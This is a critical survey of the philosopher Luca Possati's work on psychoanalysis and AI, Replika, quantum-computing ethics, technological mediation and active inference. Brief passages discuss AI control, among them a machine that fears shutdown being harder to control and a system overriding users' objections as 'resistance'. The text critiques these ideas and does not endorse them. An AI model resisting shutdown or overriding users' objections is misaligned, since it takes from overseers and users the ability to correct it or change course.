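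Cheong (2024), a book review in *AI & Society*, cites works ranging from Thomas Ogden's on projective identification to Frederick Crews's attack on Freud, *Freud: The Making of an Illusion*. Readers who side with Crews are unlikely to accept Possati's theory. Possati's defence in the 2020 paper was that cognitive science has confirmed two of Freud's basic insights, that some mental processes can never become conscious and that the self is not unified. But he had also insisted that Freud's unconscious is repressed, and the evidence he cites supports only the weaker notion of an unconscious that fails to reach consciousness.

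The paper had ended with a plan to bring together people with psychiatric problems and machine-learning systems that would analyse their language and movements. Possati wanted to see how far the systems assimilated the patients' behaviour and how the patients reacted. Neither the 2021 book nor its 2023 successor lists such a study among its chapters. The last chapter of the 2021 book is still called "Toward an Ethnographic and Psychoanalytic Study of AI".

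### Replika

Possati carried out a case study of Replika, a chatbot that offers friendship and psychological support and that critics have accused of inciting murder and suicide. Pediconi (2025) traces Replika to the death of Roman Mazurenko, who was killed by a car while walking in Moscow at the end of 2015. Mazurenko was the closest friend of the software entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda, who reread their messages and asked others close to him for theirs so that she could build a chatbot from them.

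Possati looked for traces of this mourning in the app's design and in the stories people told about it. He concluded that unconscious processes influence the design and behaviour of AI. He also thinks AI makes the unconscious less psychological and less human, presumably because part of the unconscious is now in software.

The case suits Possati's argument, perhaps too well, because Kuyda has spoken publicly about Mazurenko's death and the grief behind Replika is hardly hidden. A comparison with companion chatbots that began as ordinary products, such as Microsoft's Xiaoice, would also help. If they have the same features and effects on users, mourning explains less about Replika than it seems to.

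### General intelligence with emotions

In *Freud and the algorithm* (2021), Possati turned from interpreting AI to asking how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on cognition and the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He would start from the older regions beneath it, where the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp locate emotion. Panksepp distinguished seven basic emotional systems, including fear, rage, care and play. Possati asks how engineers could build these systems into an AGI using Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning about causes, and concludes that a "sub-cortical AGI" is the best way to solve the problem of controlling AI.

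Later large language models became far more general without any designed counterpart to Panksepp's systems, so AGI research has not needed this foundation so far. The claim about control is surprising. Care might make a machine safer, but fear and rage make a cornered animal dangerous, and a machine that feared being switched off would be harder to control. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 disclaimer, since Possati now wants to give machines something like the feelings he had declined to attribute to them.

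### Shared values and control

Possati returned to the control of AI in two books published in 2023, which are his closest approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In *Unconscious Networks*, he goes back to Freud's early view of psychoanalysis as a natural science and combines it with Latour's ideas and with biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. He calls the result "technoanalysis", and it treats the mind as a network of humans and things. According to the book's abstract, the crucial questions are how people can communicate with AI to determine shared values and objectives, and what they ultimately want from machines. Possati holds that understanding unconscious dynamics is essential to controlling AI better.

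He explains why in the introduction to *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a short collection he edited. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma about new technologies. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what harm it will do; by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping the ability to change course, even late.

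Possati then distinguishes two ways of understanding the control of AI. Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark ask how to stop a superintelligence from harming people, which Possati thinks risks "fueling apocalyptic visions". He prefers Stuart Russell's view that people have to give machines objectives but cannot define their own objectives completely and correctly. People are inconsistent and often act against their own preferences, and machines change those preferences by changing people's experience.

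The contrast is mostly one of tone. Russell also worries about superintelligent machines, and badly specified objectives are central to Bostrom's argument. Possati's introduction also gives no reason to think the danger is small, and the fact that a view may frighten people has no bearing on whether it is true.

Paul Jorion, one of the contributors, has a more concrete proposal. In *A Freudian Implementable Model of the Human Subject*, Jorion discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours because users had taught it to make racist and sexist remarks. Jorion thinks the problem was that Tay had no personal history apart from its conversations. Jorion argues that rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not be enough, so engineers should simulate how a child gradually acquires a "common moral sense" and use rules only as a complement. But Jorion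 also points out that plenty of real people talk like Tay. Since those people had childhoods, simulating one may not be enough to prevent such remarks.

Possati's own suggestion is most useful as a warning to anyone who wants machines to learn human preferences by observing behaviour. Someone who goes back to a gambling app every night may not want to, and a machine that treats the behaviour as a preference will misjudge this person. Behavioural economists make the same point without any theory of repression. Psychoanalysis would add something if it could identify the wish behind the behaviour, but analysts often disagree about that even after years with a patient. A machine that relied on such an interpretation could also do harm by treating a user's objections as resistance and carrying on. People would then lose the ability to change course that Collingridge wanted them to keep.

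## Delft and Twente: quantum ethics, human–technology relations and active inference, 2021–2026

In 2021, while still at Porto, Possati became a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology. He studied the ethical and social implications of quantum technologies for Quantum Delta NL, a Dutch quantum technology programme with money from the National Growth Fund. In 2023 he moved to his tenured post at Twente, where he is also a senior researcher in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a research programme on how new technologies change the human condition. He does not seem to have worked for ESDiT at Delft, because his TU Delft profile lists only Quantum Delta NL and the University of Twente page links ESDiT to his current job.

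At the University of Twente he has taught computer ethics, the history of psychology, and professional ethics for psychologists. He also sits on the scientific advisory board of the Active Inference Institute, so he writes about active inference, the subject of his latest book, as a committed supporter of the approach.

### Quantum computers

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, which physicists write as |ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys α and β.

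In a 2023 outline of the ethics of quantum computing, Possati argues that the technology creates a new kind of opacity. Neural networks are opaque because people can't follow so many steps. He thinks a quantum computer's opacity lies in the process itself, because nobody can observe its state before the measurement without disturbing it. He asks how anyone could then justify a decision that a quantum algorithm produced.

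But people can explain a program without a record of every intermediate state. Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of large numbers, loses this information like any other quantum algorithm. Mathematicians still understand why it works, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Quantum machine learning may be harder to explain, though mostly for reasons it would share with ordinary machine learning.

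Possati also worries about entanglement, in which two particles give correlated results however far apart they are. He imagines a hacker who entangles a photon outside a network with one inside it and then manipulates the network from a distance. This wouldn't work, because nothing the hacker does to the outside photon can change the statistics that the network's users see. Possati himself says that entanglement provides correlation and no information. The hacker could do damage while creating the entanglement, but that means interfering with the photon in the network, which users can test for.

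He is more convincing on cryptography. Shor's algorithm would let the owner of a large enough quantum computer break much of the encryption on the internet. Spies can steal encrypted documents now and read them later, so governments have to act before they know whether anyone has such a machine. Possati fears that a slow change to new systems would leave poorer countries and ordinary users exposed. He suggests that rivals such as the United States and China could seek what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which parties with different values accept the same rules for their own reasons. Less convincingly, he says that strengthening current systems with quantum-resistant algorithms would reduce citizens' privacy, although better encryption would normally protect it.

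Possati concludes that some of these problems are larger versions of those AI raises and others are completely new. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) instead approaches the subject "through a lens of continuity" with earlier technologies. Possati's examples favour continuity, since his best one concerns secrecy and unequal access, and his claims about opacity and entanglement are the weakest part of the outline.

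Useful quantum computing may need far more qubits than one machine has, so two owners might want to link their machines. In *The rationality and morality of connecting quantum computers* (2025), Possati and the Delft philosopher Vermaas compare three options. The owners could stay unconnected, make a "blind" connection in which neither can see what the other computes, or make a "governed" one in which they agree on rules and can monitor each other. The five criteria for the comparison are advantage over classical computers, gain from collaboration, equality, transparency and autonomy.

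No option is best overall. An owner with the larger machine must choose between staying ahead and sharing its power equally. Owners who connect must choose between knowing what runs on their machines and being free to run what they like. Possati and Vermaas think that mistrustful states should stay unconnected, that companies in different markets should choose a governed connection so that they can trace illegal uses, and that hospitals should choose a blind connection to protect patients' data.

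The cases are sensible, but the treatment of equality is a little confusing. In the comparison, connecting makes the two owners equal whatever the size of their machines. But under the decision procedure at the end, owners should postpone connecting if one machine has about twice as many qubits as the other, unless they first agree on guarantees or a fair division of revenue. Equal access to a shared machine is evidently not enough for equality, because the owner of the larger machine can threaten to leave. The comparison should have included this threat.

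### Mediation and breakdowns

At Twente, Possati turned to technological mediation, the way a technology shapes how people perceive, act and understand themselves. The idea is central to postphenomenology, a movement that the American philosopher Don Ihde founded to study how particular technologies affect experience. Glasses, for example, change what wearers can see, though wearers mostly don't notice them. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes the more radical claim that people and their world take shape together through technology.

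Ihde drew on Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter who thinks about the job while working and notices the hammer only when it breaks or goes missing. In *Mediation and Anti-Mediation*, Possati (2024) objects that postphenomenologists have adopted this contrast and therefore treat a broken thing as junk, outside mediation. He prefers the historian Peter Galison's account of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, in which the investigation began with a hole in the wing and eventually uncovered NASA's general attitude to dangerous technology. A breakdown can reveal what people miss while things run smoothly, much as Possati had earlier said of computer errors.

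His main claim in the article is that breakdowns also protect people. He takes the idea of immunization partly from the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, who argues that a body or a community defends itself by taking in a limited amount of what threatens it, as with a vaccine. Possati thinks that mediation needs a balance between people, technology and the world. He calls it "anti-mediation" when technology takes over, for example when someone comes to prefer video games to real life. Errors and anomalies prevent this by interrupting the relationship. He had called noise itself an anti-mediation in the title of a 2023 paper, so the term seems to have changed its meaning.

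He begins with a woman he calls Emma, whose story he says is true. She told Woebot, a mental health chatbot, that she felt as if she didn't want to wake up anymore, and it suggested deep breathing. Possati recognises that the bot missed what could have been a serious crisis and that Emma ended up lonelier, but he suggests that the failure also gave her a chance to see that a machine could not save her.

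The comparison with a vaccine doesn't hold here, because doctors choose a vaccine's dose and test it first, whereas nobody chose how badly Woebot would fail or checked that Emma could bear it. She would have learned the same limits more safely from a chatbot that detected the crisis and put her in touch with a person.

Another of Possati's examples is the training of machine-learning models, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce the difference between its output and the right answer. Engineers call this difference an error, but it is a measurement in a process that is working properly, and it is hard to see how it protects anyone from technology. He also discusses the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. These robots have not malfunctioned either, and Possati can include the example only because he counts "anomalies", irregularities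 in the relationship between people and a technology, alongside technical errors. This makes the theory very broad, since almost any unpleasant experience with a machine could count as protection. He accepts that a full theory would need a typology of errors.

To explain people's discomfort with robots, Possati cited Ciano Aydin, who holds that a humanlike robot confronts people with something strange in themselves. The two then began to write together, and the University of Twente page lists two of their papers from 2025. *To Repair or Not to Repair?* examines the decision that follows a breakdown and connects it with what the subtitle calls "disclosing the subject". *Less and more than data* uses Lacan to study how people form a self in an age of data mining. The choice of Lacan makes sense because a data profile could be a later counterpart to the child's image in the mirror, though the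 person may never see the profile.

### *Design for Entropy*

MIT Press published Possati's latest book, *Design for Entropy*, in September 2026. Possati (2026) argues that any artefact is a network of predictions about human behaviour and its environment. A staircase, for instance, depends on a guess about how high people can comfortably lift their feet. He bases this view on active inference and the free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain and later extended to living things in general.

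In active inference, an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses. The agent can't observe the state of the world directly, so it has a model of how hidden states produce observations. Variational free energy measures how badly the agent's current belief and its model fit an observation:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here *s* is the hidden state and *o* is the observation. The agent's current belief about the state is q(s), and p(s|o) is the belief it should have after the observation, according to its model and Bayes' rule. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o), and it is zero only when they are the same. The probability of the observation under the model is p(o), and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and it is large when the observation was unlikely. Since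 KL is never negative, F is never lower than the surprise.

A simple example, which is not Possati's, is a door that opens either by pushing or by pulling. Suppose someone believes with probability 0.8 that it is a push door, and knows that 30% of push doors and 90% of pull doors have a grip handle. Then they see a grip. The probability of seeing one was 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the surprise is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. By Bayes' rule, their belief that it is a push door should fall to 0.24 / 0.42, or about 0.57. Before they update their belief, KL is about 0.12 and F is about 0.98. Afterwards, KL is zero and F is about 0.87.

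Changing one's mind can't reduce F any further, because the surprise remains. Acting can change what the person observes next, though, so active inference also compares possible actions by their expected free energy. This combines the risk of outcomes the person doesn't want with the ambiguity that will remain. A light push on the door might be worthwhile just to find out which way it opens.

The example also suggests how a designer could use the theory. If every door without a grip has a flat plate instead, someone who sees a plate should become about 97% sure that the door opens with a push. People who see a grip remain unsure because so many push doors have one. A builder could reduce this uncertainty by taking the grips off the push doors, without teaching anyone anything.

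Possati goes much further than such examples require, holding that an active inference agent is by definition a technological agent, which survives by building, reshaping and living in a "predictive niche", roughly an environment it can anticipate. This definition seems too broad, because supporters of the free energy principle apply the principle to all living organisms, and few people would call a bacterium technological. The claim about artefacts is easier to accept, because designers do have to guess what people will do.

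The book's practical proposal is the Designer-Artifact-User model, a software tool based on active inference for designing what users experience. Including all three is useful because their expectations can differ. For example, an architect might put a grip on a push door because it looks elegant, and visitors will then pull it. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction*, had already reviewed how active inference could model the loop between a person and a computer, both to help designers in advance and to adapt an interface during use. Possati's claim is broader and covers artefacts of every kind.

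His case studies of smartphones, adaptive robots and smart cities are well chosen, because prediction becomes harder from one to the next. A phone can learn the habits of one owner. A robot that adapts to people has to revise its predictions while they are also adapting to it. A smart city has to do this at once for thousands of people who may want different things. Traffic lights that suit drivers can leave pedestrians waiting, so a designer who treats "the user" as a single agent could easily miss a political conflict.

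Possati also discusses digital addiction and depression, which raise a difficulty for using free energy as a standard for good design. Someone who checks their phone every five minutes is easy to predict and mostly finds what they expected, so by that standard the phone is well designed. Active inference models can include people's preferences, but then the designer has to know what those preferences are. Possati had met the same problem in 2023, when he pointed out that people often act against their own preferences, and the mathematics of active inference doesn't solve it.

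In promotional quotes on the book's Penguin Random House page, Friston calls the book "bold and compelling", and Maxwell Ramstead, who also works on the free energy principle, welcomes the move from explaining things with the principle to designing things with it. Both have an obvious interest in seeing the theory spread. No independent review seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after publication.

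### Two simulated rooms

Two papers from 2026 show in more detail how Possati uses active inference. *How light reshapes the mind* (Possati, 2026) simulates someone reading for five hours under shared lighting, and presents the work as part of a broader programme on how people interact with technology. The simulated reader may be focused, distracted or fatigued, but can't tell directly which. Every 20 minutes, the reader guesses which from their reading performance and eye movements, then continues, rereads or takes a break. The light's brightness affects how well the reader can judge their own state, its effect on the body's arousal changes how much poor performance bothers them, and its colour nudges them towards work or rest.

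The best-lit desk gave the best results in moderate light, but the order reversed in intense, cool light. A reader in the far corner, with 402 lux, averaged 71.3 words a minute, compared with 59.9 for one under 1,200 lux of glare. The reader in the corner noticed that they were getting tired and took breaks, while the other carried on without noticing.

Possati chose the reading speeds and other values because they seemed plausible, and says the model still needs testing on real people. One advantage of the model is that someone could do this with a few desks and lamps. Measuring reading speed alone would not be enough, because Possati built a direct speed penalty for glare into the model, and a much simpler theory, that people read slowly when they can't see the page properly, also predicts faster reading in the corner. The number of breaks would be a better test, because the simpler theory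 gives no reason to expect more of them in the corner.

The other, more ambitious simulation, in Possati's *ICU Delirium as a Failure of Predictive Synchronization* (2026), models delirium in intensive care, which affects 40–80% of patients on ventilators. It treats the patient and the room as two agents that try to predict each other. The "room" is the staff or automated system that monitors the patient and adjusts the light and sound. If the room's predictions about the patient keep failing, the patient's beliefs become so rigid that new observations no longer change them. The patient's signals then fit the room's model even less well, so its predictions get worse and the cycle continues.

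Possati measured the room's error as −ln Q(s*), where Q(s*) is the probability the room's model assigned to the patient's true state. He compared four versions of the simulation. When the room formed beliefs about the patient, its ability to predict the patient's state was closely associated with delirium. When it formed no such beliefs, nearly all the simulated patients became delirious and the association was weak. The feedback that makes the patient's beliefs rigid is the core of Possati's explanation, yet it did not strengthen the association. It only separated the more vulnerable patients from the others more clearly.

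Possati calls the model a "hypothesis generator" and used no patient data to set its values. Doctors can't observe s* and would have to estimate it from physiological signals. For now, the simulation shows that his idea is coherent enough to program. Possati says it supports the view that the environment takes part in what happens to a patient, which connects it with his work on mediation, but he built that view into the model by making the room an active participant.

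### Nave's critique

Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, attacks the free energy principle itself in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), which MIT Press published a year before Possati's book. The principle belongs to a tradition that explains purposeful behaviour in both guided missiles and animals as feedback control. According to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, Nave argues that feedback control can't explain living organisms, because they are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism. Unlike a missile, an animal has to keep rebuilding the body that controls its behaviour.

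If Nave is right, Possati's claim that agents survive by building a predictable niche leaves out most of what survival involves. A person needs food because their body is constantly breaking down, not only because they predicted a meal. The objection applies much less to his account of artefacts, since phones and traffic systems don't produce themselves, and feedback control describes well how many of them work.

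Possati could reply that he needs active inference only to model people, which is how his two simulations use it. A model of a reader can be useful without explaining why the reader is alive. But he would then have to give up the claim that active inference agents are technological by definition, and with it much of the book's attempt to say what technology is. Designers would also still face the problem, made more pressing by Nave's argument, that a system may predict very accurately what people will do without containing any information about what they need.
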